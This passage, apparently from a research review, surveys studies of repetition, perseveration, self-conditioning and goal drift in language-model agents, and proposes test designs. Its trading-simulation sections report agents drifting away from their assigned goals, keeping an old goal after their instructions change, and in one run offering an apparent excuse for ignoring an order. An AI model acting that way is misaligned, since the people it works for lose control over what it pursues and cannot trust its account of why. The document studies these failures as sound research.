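Most of the difference went to other buttons, whose share rose from 8 to 35 per cent, while the best-paying button's share rose only from 22 to 30 per cent. Some of this is useful exploration, since an untried button might pay best, but the other buttons also include some that had already paid less. Rewards weakened the bias towards the frequent button, but with many repeats that button still had a large share after training.

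### Right reasoning, wrong button

Even the 27B model often failed to act on its own calculations. Schmied and colleagues told it to follow a strategy called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which gives each button a score. In the version the model wrote out, the score is

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of this button. The second term is larger for buttons with fewer presses, and an untried button has an infinite score. The model had to compute the scores and press the button with the highest one.

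The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. But when the calculation was right, it still pressed the best button among those already tried in 58 per cent of cases, and the button with the highest score in only 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent instead of 58.) In a published example, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it.

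Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. By itself, it is not evidence of a habit. In the example, green was both the most frequent button and the one that had given the best rewards, so either its frequency or its rewards could explain the choice.

The gap can also occur when the model has nothing to repeat. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a text maze with a key and a locked door. At each step, the model saw the current maze but none of its earlier moves. The researchers estimated from its activations what information it held about its position, and inferred from its moves which positions it preferred. From these estimates, they calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move.

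The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it could reason first. In three examples, the model correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. Earlier moves can't have caused this, because the context contained none. An agent that identifies a move as bad and still repeats it may therefore have a general problem acting on correct information, and a test for habit has to measure how much repetition adds to that problem.

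### Recent outcomes and early commitment

Some models respond too strongly to the latest outcome, which is close to the opposite of frequency bias. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people 100 choices between two options, showing the outcomes of both after each choice. A rule that always picks the option that did better in the last round matched 67 per cent of the people's choices and between 78 and 91 per cent of the models', depending on the model and how it received the history. After a rare loss of ten points, the models avoided the risky option for one round, then chose it almost as often as before.

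In other experiments, models hardly reacted to losses. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B two buttons with the same average payoff, so it had no lasting reason to prefer either. In most runs, it still settled on one after a few presses and stayed with it. Raising the temperature barely changed this, even at levels where the model began to give invalid answers. Late in an example run, the model's choice was already fixed before it wrote out its reasoning.

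*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found the same early commitment in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models chose between two planets, each with a 25 per cent chance of gold. At temperature 0, they chose the same planet for at least 80 per cent of their choices in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. After finding nothing, they switched planets only 3 to 9 per cent of the time.

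Differences in feedback may partly explain why these results differ from Horowitz and Plonsky's. Their players saw what the other option would have given, so a bad round often came with evidence that switching would have been better. In the planet task, a player who finds nothing on one planet doesn't see what the other would have given.

To explain the rigid choices, the planet study fitted a cached-value model with a learning rate and a second number that controls how strictly choices follow the values. The fitted learning rates were low, and the second number was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

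The fitted numbers do not fully account for the behaviour, however. Count gold as 1 and nothing as 0, so that the value of a planet visited many times is about 0.25. If the other planet still has its starting value of zero, the probability of staying is

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.78

A player with these values would switch about 22 per cent of the time, far more often than the language models did after a loss. Raising the limit of 5 could remove this difference, but so could adding a tendency to repeat the last choice. The fitted model had no term for such a tendency, and the researchers suggest including one.

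*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models choices in three cooperation games and estimates a repetition bias alongside what the agent values, how far it plans ahead and how often it acts at random. This is better than attributing every repeated choice to preference. But in an ordinary history, an agent mostly repeats actions that have brought high rewards, and then no statistical model can reliably separate the influence of repetition from that of reward. Separating them requires a history in which the most repeated actions are not consistently the most rewarded.

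### When the best option changes

In reversal learning, one option gives more reward at first and the other gives more later, without any announcement. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports such a test on Centaur, a language model tuned on human choices. One option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time for 50 rounds, and then the two options swapped reward rates. On average, Centaur's preference for the old option weakened only a little, and in some runs not at all.

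Psychologists also use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. An error is perseverative if it follows the old rule. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), perseverative errors outnumbered other errors in every version of the test. This is weak evidence of rigidity, because a player has to make at least one such error to learn that the rule has changed, so perseverative errors will also outnumber others in a model that makes few careless mistakes. Models also differ a good deal in persistence. In a task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 persisted longer than people did with a goal that had stopped being the best one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people.

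Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, applied this kind of test to agents with tools. The agents scheduled meetings with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, group A for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved each session and continued it for another 25 turns in three ways: B kept working, A worked again, or group C worked for the first time. The table shows how often the agents called no working scheduling tool in those last 25 turns.

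| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |

All four models had the most trouble with the group of tools that had never worked before, even though every call to a broken tool returned a failure. GPT-5.5 did best, partly because it often called several groups in the same turn, which wastes calls but usually reaches a group that works.

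Not all of these misses are perseveration. Ye points out that returning to the old group counts as perseveration only if the agent had first settled on that group. Some DeepSeek runs picked one group early and stayed with it throughout, whether or not it worked.

Ye also told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. When group C was the one that worked, this eliminated misses for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had missed on 18 and 36 per cent of turns by the measure used here. Gemini's miss rate fell only from 61 to 52 per cent, and MiMo's rose from 34 to 44. The two stronger models could therefore switch when given a rule, unlike Gumaan's small models, which kept favouring failed calls after being told not to repeat them. But an agent can follow Ye's rule without working out the consequences of its actions, so the improvement is not yet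 evidence of goal-directed control.

### Half of a devaluation test

The button test resembles outcome devaluation. In both, a repeated action has a poor outcome, and researchers measure the next choice before giving any new feedback. But the red button never gave a good reward, and nothing about it changed between the history and the choice. A model can pick green just by comparing the rewards in its context, whereas devaluation requires it to apply new information about an outcome to an action it hasn't taken since getting that information.

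Devaluation can't distinguish a cached value from a value-free habit. The button test can distinguish value-free repetition from choices that depend on reward, but it can't distinguish a cached value from a goal, because both would lead the model to choose green. Gemma 2 2B's choices fit the value-free account, and the 27B model's fit either of the other two. Schmied and colleagues wrote the repeated presses themselves, so even the small model's result shows the effect of a transcript, which may differ from the effect of the model's own past choices.

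Ye's tool test comes closer to devaluation in one respect, because the broken tools had been useful earlier. However, the agents learned about the change through failed calls, which would also gradually lower a cached value. The tools they had used most were often the ones that had worked best.

### A devaluation test for agents

Developers sometimes see behaviour that looks like a failed devaluation test. JetBrains' *When Tool Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025) describes a coding agent whose developer removed its tools and asked for a summary of the work so far. The agent answered with another call to read a directory. Its context was full of tool calls, so repetition is a plausible cause. But the agent may also have misunderstood the request, and we can't tell which from a single case.

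A controlled version could use an agent that writes buying reports. One tool fetches price lists and another fetches customer reviews. The instructions state how many points each document earns, so the agent doesn't need many calls to learn their value. The test would have three steps:

1. The agent makes 20 successful calls. In a "frequency" history, 16 of them fetch prices and 4 fetch reviews, and both documents earn the same. In a "value" history, there are 10 calls of each kind, but price lists earn more.
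2. The researchers change the outcome while the agent makes no calls. To devalue it, they hand the agent several price lists and show that these now earn nothing. To break the link instead, they leave the points as they are and let price lists arrive every round without a call.
3. They record the probability of each tool call at the next step, before any new result enters the context.

Schulz and Scheuber allow for devaluing an outcome either silently, in a separate phase, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The silent version is harder because the agent has to combine two facts that are not connected anywhere in its context, that its tool fetches price lists and that price lists no longer have value. Telling the agent outright may test little more than whether it follows instructions.

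The three accounts of habit and goals make different predictions. The percentages below are invented and show the probability of calling the price tool before and after the change:

| Account | Frequency history | Value history |
|---|---|---|
| Value-free habit | 80% → 80% | 50% → 50% |
| Cached value | 50% → 50% | 80% → 80% |
| Goal-directed action | 50% → 5% | 80% → 5% |

Whether repetition or reward produces the agent's initial preference distinguishes a value-free habit from a cached value. The behavior is goal-directed if that preference drops once the agent learns that the outcome has been devalued or that the tool no longer produces it, before the agent calls the tool again. The predictions are the same for both changes, because only under the goal-directed account can the agent use either kind of information without calling the tool again.

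A real agent will probably show a mixture, so the test also needs a balanced history, with ten calls to each tool and equal points. Suppose the news lowers the probability of calling the price tool from 80 to 30 per cent after the frequency history and from 50 to 10 per cent after the balanced one. The gap between the two histories shrinks from 30 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the news weakened the effect of repetition. In log-odds, the gap shrinks only from 1.39 to 1.35, so on that scale the agent has taken the news into account and repetition affects its choice almost as strongly as before.

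### Controls

The balanced and frequency histories have the same length and the same number of successes, so neither length nor success count can explain a difference between them. The researchers should also vary the number of repeats, as Schmied and colleagues did, since a value-free habit should grow with each repeat. To control for the change itself, some agents should receive the same unrequested price lists with their points intact.

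A model can favor a word for reasons unrelated to the task, such as "blue" being more common than "magenta" in most text. Schmied and colleagues shuffled the button labels in one of their methods to deal with this. Here, the researchers could give the tools random names in each run. In a separate condition, they could also rename the price tool after the history ends and tell the agent the new name. If the preference disappears, it depended on copying the old name, but if it survives, it is tied to what the tool does.

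Researchers could test whether the agent's own actions matter by showing it the same 20 calls either as its own work or as a log from someone else. Equal effects would suggest that exposure to the text causes the repetition, and only a stronger effect for the agent's own calls would resemble a habit in the ordinary sense.

The link between calls and results needs a separate control. Animal research has a suitable design, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapted this design to pairs of identical copies of a small language model. In one experiment, both copies trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. For the buying agent, two transcripts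 could contain the same calls and the same number of price lists, but the lists would follow the calls in only one. A value-free habit should be equally strong after both transcripts, while a goal-directed agent should favour the tool only after the one in which calling it affected whether a price list appeared.

The researchers must also check that the agent understood the change. They can ask it what a price list now earns and which tool fetches it, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions don't influence its choice. If it answers wrongly, its continued calls are not evidence of habit. Even if it answers correctly, the knowing-doing gap could explain the calls, which is why the comparison with the balanced history matters.

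Schulz and Scheuber suggest another check, because a model may be behaving the way texts about habits describe. Before the experiment, researchers give the same transcript to models from other developers and have them predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the result can't distinguish a habit from a continuation of familiar text.

With a reasoning model, the result depends on when the choice is measured. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. The model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, and in the median case its preference stopped changing about halfway through. A test of the buying agent should therefore force a choice both before and after it reasons. If repetition affects only the first choice, the agent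 has a tendency that its reasoning can override, but if repetition also affects the second, more time to think won't remove the effect.

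## Whether agents carry earlier errors and goals forward in long tasks

In the button and tool tests, researchers arrange an agent's history and then measure its next choices. In ordinary work, the agent builds up its own history, including mistakes and finished subtasks. Because some models have a frequency bias, these mistakes and subtasks could influence what the agent does later.

### A running sum with errors in its history

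Long tasks often fail even if one mistake has no effect on the next. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p multiplied by itself H times. That chance falls to s at a length of

H = ln s / ln p

If accuracy per step stays constant, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. Frequent failure on long tasks is therefore not evidence that errors cause further errors. Evidence for that would have to show that accuracy on single steps falls because of earlier errors.

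Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "brain" −45, the correct totals are 88, 57 and 12. Turn accuracy measures whether each update is right given the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model that writes 88, 56 and 11 has made only one error.

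The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could explain the decline. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length caused part of their decline. Models with more than 200 billion weights stayed almost perfectly accurate. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B). Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

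Self-conditioning is less specific than the self-reinforcement of a sentence. The wrong totals differ from turn to turn, so the model has no particular wrong answer to copy, but mistakes in general become more probable. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will follow an error-filled record with more errors. A looping model may similarly treat its own copies as evidence that the text is repetitive.

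They also read annotated failures from three sets of more realistic agent tasks, and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough because a reader has to judge why each agent failed, and an agent that keeps rewording the same search may just have no better idea.

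### What thinking fixes

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the running-sum task. Qwen3 models that did this were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to give correct answers rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that the models may have relied less on the history because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

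Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning. When the researchers left the reasoning out of earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning altogether, despite explicit instructions to reason. They had copied the way they answered in earlier turns, although the answers themselves were different each time. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks contained errors and filled up the context.

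Thinking protects only partly on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models a problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, which the models had to check before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, with 16 answers to each.

| Model | No wrong solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
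| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when the models were told that the earlier solution was wrong. Cheng and colleagues examined what the models kept from that solution using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong one were closer to it than solutions written from scratch, so the models had kept part of its structure while trying to write something new.

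The history in the running-sum task contained only totals, while the wrong solutions in the other study contained reasoning that a model could follow. Most of those solutions came from other models, so the main experiment shows the effect of reading errors rather than making them. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, and its accuracy gradually declined.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that agents reject a false claim more often when the context attributes it to an outside source than when the same words appear in the agent's own thoughts. The paper attributes this difference to the chat format. It also found that the agents often worked out the right answer anyway, without saying that the claim was wrong.

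Agents also recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors to see whether recovering from one helped agents recover from the next. They recovered from 57 per cent of the later errors overall, and from 76 per cent when both errors were of the same type. The higher rate may just reflect that some types are easier to fix. Agents could also be copying their earlier correction, which is in the context along with the mistake.

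### A wrong number that stays wrong

An error can persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, the model wrote how many it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers, or reported a duplicate if the code had come up before. Its answers stayed in the context, and it never got the count wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps).

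Serval then changed the count in one of the model's answers to be ten too high, at some point after the first 100 records. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 records later. When a reminder came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

The task requires the model to add one to the previous count, and the model did that correctly from a wrong starting point. An error can therefore persist without habit or self-conditioning, and a long series of wrong answers in an agent's log may result from only one mistake.

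Irrelevant text can also cause the first mistake. A block of it before each record made the count fail in every run but hardly affected the model's additions. In a later experiment over 200 records, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with this block and in none when a reminder of the true count followed it. A neutral sentence of the same length did not help (19 failures). A single reminder after the first error restored the count for at least five steps in only 8 of 15 runs, and in 4 of those the count later went wrong again.

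Missed duplicates and false alarms rose from about 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of steps late in the task. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, although that left just five late errors on each of the two machines. Some of the decline in long tasks is probably not caused by self-conditioning.

### Trimming the history

If errors in the context cause more errors, deleting them should help. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to the most recent turns of the running sum, and the model stayed accurate for longer when the window was shorter. Wan and colleagues improved their agents the same way. A short window removes old errors and also shortens the context, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The method also suits this task unusually well, because each step requires only the last total and the next word.

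*The Handoff Tax* (2026) gives further evidence from tasks that a cheap model began and a stronger one finished. When the stronger model had the full transcript, it closed only 47 per cent of the quality gap between the two models in a Claude pair and 36 per cent in a GPT pair. Dropping the cheap model's transcript improved the results.

A transcript can also do good. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, swapped models between sessions of shopping, travel planning and web search, and measured how far the newcomer's behaviour moved towards its predecessor's:

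shift = (behaviour after the swap − own usual behaviour) / (predecessor's usual behaviour − own usual behaviour)

Suppose a small model normally uses four words to search a shop and a large one uses twelve. If the small model uses ten after taking over from the large one, it has moved three-quarters of the way to the large model's usual length, so the shift is 0.75. Choi and colleagues found such shifts in both directions, in how models worded searches, used tools and how often they checked their work. The table shows the average share of remaining tasks that two Qwen3.5 models completed when given different amounts of the history.

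| Model taking over | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, from 4B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| 4B, from 27B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |

Trimming an earlier model's transcript removes useful methods along with harmful ones. The large model did better without the small model's full transcript, but the small model lost about half of its successes without the large model's full transcript. Some of that loss may come from missing facts rather than missing examples of good method. When Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures, weaker predecessors still lowered performance and stronger ones still raised it, so the earlier outcomes do not fully explain the effect.

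### A temporary goal in a trading simulation

Methods can therefore pass from a transcript to the agent that continues it. Goals might too, and this could be one cause of goal drift, an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund with four models from 2024. In each step, which represents three months, the agent receives money, news and growth forecasts, and uses tools to look up companies' emissions and to trade. Fast-growing stocks have high emissions, so the agent can't serve both profit and the climate.

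In the main test, the agent's standing instructions, called the system prompt, were to minimise emissions, but first to maximise profits until the fund managed 5 billion dollars. This first phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, or about 90,000 tokens at the longest. The agent then had 10 steps to pursue the emissions goal. Nobody announced the change, so the agent had to check the fund's size itself. It had instructions to sell high-emission stocks once the fund was large enough. In some runs, the last 10 steps also included emails and news articles with arguments for profit.

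Arike and colleagues compared each agent with a baseline run that had no temporary phase, no old holdings and no pressure. They used two scores:

drift through action = (baseline's share of money put into low-emission stocks) − (agent's share)

drift through inaction = (agent's final share of high-emission holdings) − (baseline's share)

Negative results count as zero. If the baseline puts 80 per cent of its available money into low-emission stocks and the agent puts in 60 per cent, the agent's drift through action is 0.2. If high-emission stocks make up 50 per cent of the agent's final portfolio and 10 per cent of the baseline's, the agent's drift through inaction is 0.4.

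Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase, but the models differed widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and barely drifted through inaction in the hardest conditions. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku invested almost all its new money correctly, but it kept more of its old stocks after longer temporary phases. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. All 20 runs of a model in a given condition continued the same temporary phase, so the evidence is narrower than the number of runs implies.

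### Distance in tokens or copying

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the instructions and the final steps, and it also supplies more examples of profit-seeking. To separate the two effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than after a real temporary phase (except for Haiku's drift through inaction) and rose only slightly with length, so distance in tokens explains little of the drift.

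To test for copying, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random characters. An agent that continued this pattern would write more gibberish and make no trades, which counts as maximum drift. Drift increased with the number of gibberish examples, and the models that had drifted most in the original test were generally the most affected in this one.

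This shows that the models copy their own earlier turns, even meaningless ones. It does not show that they copy profit-seeking, because the random sentences expressed no goal. The correlations between the two tests ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, but each was calculated from only five phase lengths, and most were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the result "only suggestive evidence", but they also describe copying as the primary mechanism of drift, which such correlations cannot establish.

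In a more informative experiment, reported in an appendix, the researchers emptied the context at the end of the temporary phase but left the agent its instructions and portfolio. Drift then no longer rose significantly with the length of the phase, so something in the transcript must have caused the increase, rather than the old holdings making the task too complicated. The experiment doesn't identify what, because emptying the context removes the agent's actions, its reasoning and the user's messages together.

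### Newer models and inherited drift

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models released in 2025. They used a simpler score. When the agent has invested all its money, the score is effectively the share of its portfolio in the wrong kind of stock, so the agent can return to zero by selling that stock. In one 30-step test, the agent's goal was profit, but messages urged it to protect the environment. Every newer model stayed at or near zero. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

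The newer models were less reliable when they continued another model's run. Menon and colleagues took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards green stocks, and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. Results varied considerably between runs of the same model, and all runs started from the same transcript.

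In a second version, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps, then continued for 10 more steps when it should have been maximising profit. A newer model then took over. In a third version, the goal-reversal test, each model continued its own work. It pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers, without telling the model, rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The first two columns below show whether a model consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps.

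| Model | Takeover, 16-step goal | Takeover, 32-step goal | Own goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | switches |
| GPT-5-mini | no | no | switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | no | switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | yes | no | switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | no | keeps old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | no | no | usually switches |
| Qwen3-235B | no | no | keeps old goal |

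Thinking changed the outcome for Claude in the goal-reversal test and for Gemini after the 16-step goal, but it was not enough for either model after the 32-step goal. This is weaker protection than in the running-sum task. There, a model can ignore its old answers and recompute the total, but a trading agent has to deal with the portfolio its earlier decisions created.

The results don't support Menon and colleagues' suspicion that models would follow their own transcripts more closely than another model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably dropped its own old goal but adopted the goal drift in GPT-4o mini's transcript, while Qwen3-235B followed the transcript in both cases. A proper test would show a model the same 15 steps labelled once as its own and once as another model's, as proposed for the buying agent.

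### Rival explanations of drift

The takeover experiments show that the inherited situation causes drift, because the same models barely drifted when they started afresh. But a model that takes over inherits GPT-4o mini's portfolio and reasoning together with the messages that praised the fund for changing direction. It might copy the earlier actions, or it might infer from 30 quarters of tolerated green investment that its employer wants more.

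The goal-reversal test has the same ambiguity. After the prompt changes, the context shows an agent that has apparently defied its instructions for 15 quarters, and new messages arguing for profit keep coming. In one run, the thinking version of Claude concluded that it had been doing the opposite of its job and decided to sell everything. In another run, the standard version ranked the stocks by growth and bought more of the best two. It may have overlooked the new instruction, or given more weight to what it had been doing.

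Preferences from training could also matter. Arike and colleagues found more drift from profit towards low emissions than in the other direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), which tested agents on realistic programming tasks, identifies three likely factors in drift: how well the instruction fits the model's values, pressure from the surroundings, and accumulated context, which is the only one of the three related to repetition.

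General weakness in obeying the system prompt is a less likely cause. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user in these conflicts, but it switched goals easily in the reversal test.

Drift also depends on the setting. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, an agent orders an emergency room queue. It has to put insured patients first, while messages urge it to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably after taking over a transcript that already showed drift. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and the agent can correct the order in a single step.

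Even if copying is the cause, the agent copies less exactly than a model in a repetition loop. The available stocks change each quarter, so an agent that keeps buying low-emission stocks has to look up emissions and apply a criterion to new names. Xu and colleagues could add another copy of a sentence and leave everything else the same, but another quarter of trading also adds new messages, holdings and reasoning. No one has yet measured how the probability of a strategy depends on the number of times it has occurred with the rest of the context held fixed, so these experiments do not establish that strategies reinforce themselves.

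### Why agents keep their old holdings

After the 32-step takeover, most models put their new money into profitable stocks, as they should, but did not sell the green stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget, including earlier investments. There are at least three possible reasons. The agent may be continuing a routine of buying each quarter without selling, it may misunderstand what to do with old investments, or its goal may have changed.

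Misunderstanding explains some cases. The prompt originally did not mention existing investments. When Menon and colleagues added a line about them, GPT-5-mini's adherence went from imperfect to consistent, but most other models improved only slightly or not at all.

One run by Qwen3-235B shows how hard the reasons are to separate. The model correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and called two green stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them, saying it had received no explicit order to sell. The transcript contains no sign of a changed goal. The model seems either to have misunderstood what it was authorized to do or to have continued its routine and made up an excuse.

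Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run what goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the right one. After a temporary phase without pressure, agents that answered wrongly almost always described a mixture of the two goals, and only GPT-4o mini named profit alone. With pressure, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of runs. Across models, the goals agents named largely matched the trades they made.

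A model's statements about its goal are imperfect evidence, since it can infer a goal from the trades in its context, as any reader could. The statements also did not always match the model's behaviour. After the two longest temporary phases without pressure, Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o but misstated its goal more often. In one run, asking GPT-4o about its goal led it to restate its instructions and list two high-emission stocks for immediate sale. Its goal had probably not changed, since a reminder was enough to make GPT-4o return to it.

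A further experiment could separate the three explanations. The researchers would sell the old holdings on the agent's behalf and hand it the cash.

| Reason for keeping old stocks | New money goes to | After a clear order to sell | After someone else sells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine of buying without selling | stocks that fit the assigned goal | may still hold on | does not buy them back |
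| Misunderstanding | stocks that fit the assigned goal | sells | does not buy them back |
| Changed goal | stocks that fit the old goal | sells reluctantly or replaces them with similar ones | buys them or similar ones back |

By this standard, most newer models do not seem to have changed goals after the 32-step takeover, because they invested new money correctly. Qwen3-235B is an exception in at least one run, where it planned to buy the stock with the lowest emissions. Even then, it was continuing a transcript full of such purchases.

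### When a temporary goal has become a lasting one

Researchers call the change of a temporary goal into a permanent one intrinsification. Continued buying is not enough to show that this has happened, because a habit would also continue. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for three signs of a goal inside a model: the intention is present before the action begins, the same internal state guides action in different circumstances, and it lasts while the agent carries out the task. The paper also cites Cohen and Levesque, who argued in 1990 that an agent should drop a goal once it has achieved it or found it impossible. A temporary goal that has become permanent would show the three signs and continue past that point.

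In the trading simulation, the agent would first have to recognize that the temporary phase was over, which the researchers could check by asking a separate copy of it. It would then have to put profit ahead of reducing emissions without messages urging it to. The most important test would be to block its usual method, as jamming the lever does for the rat. If the fast-growing stocks disappeared from the market, an agent still pursuing profit should try other ways to make it, such as negotiating lower fees through a tool it had never used.

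The comparison should also include an agent that never had the temporary goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but was also drawn to goal-like objects with no use in the task. The paper suggests that the agent had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Without this control, researchers could mistake a preference from training for a goal left over from an earlier subtask.

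Finally, the researchers could replace the agent's transcript with a neutral summary that lists its holdings and states that the temporary phase is over. If the agent then stopped pursuing profit, the pursuit would have depended on the record of its earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues' experiment with the emptied context suggests that this was true of the models of 2024. GPT-4o mini came closest to showing a lasting goal, since under pressure it both bought the wrong stocks and named profit as its aim. However, it was using the same tools and making the same kinds of purchase as before, and it had been told by email that profit was right.

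## Whether a repeated pattern can outlast its context

Clearing the context normally ends a repetition loop, because the loop has not changed the model's weights. But developers keep much of what agents write. Software copies notes and records of finished tasks into the contexts of later runs, and some of a model's output becomes training data for the next version. Someone can still remove a pattern that survives in notes by deleting those notes, but a pattern that survives through training becomes part of the weights.

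### Records and lessons from earlier runs

Many agents have a memory, a store of text outside the context. After each task, the software saves it with the agent's answer. Before a new task, the software looks up similar records and adds them to the context. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o mini. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the new answer often resembled the stored answer. The table shows success rates for two of the agents, one that queries hospital records and one that plans a car's path.

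| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Only answers that passed a check against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Similar tasks tend to have similar answers anyway, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the agents copied their records. Xiong and colleagues therefore gave the driving agent the same past tasks, but with the correct paths in place of its own answers. The agent did better with the corrected records, and the gap widened over time when it stored every answer, so its earlier errors had harmed its work in later contexts.

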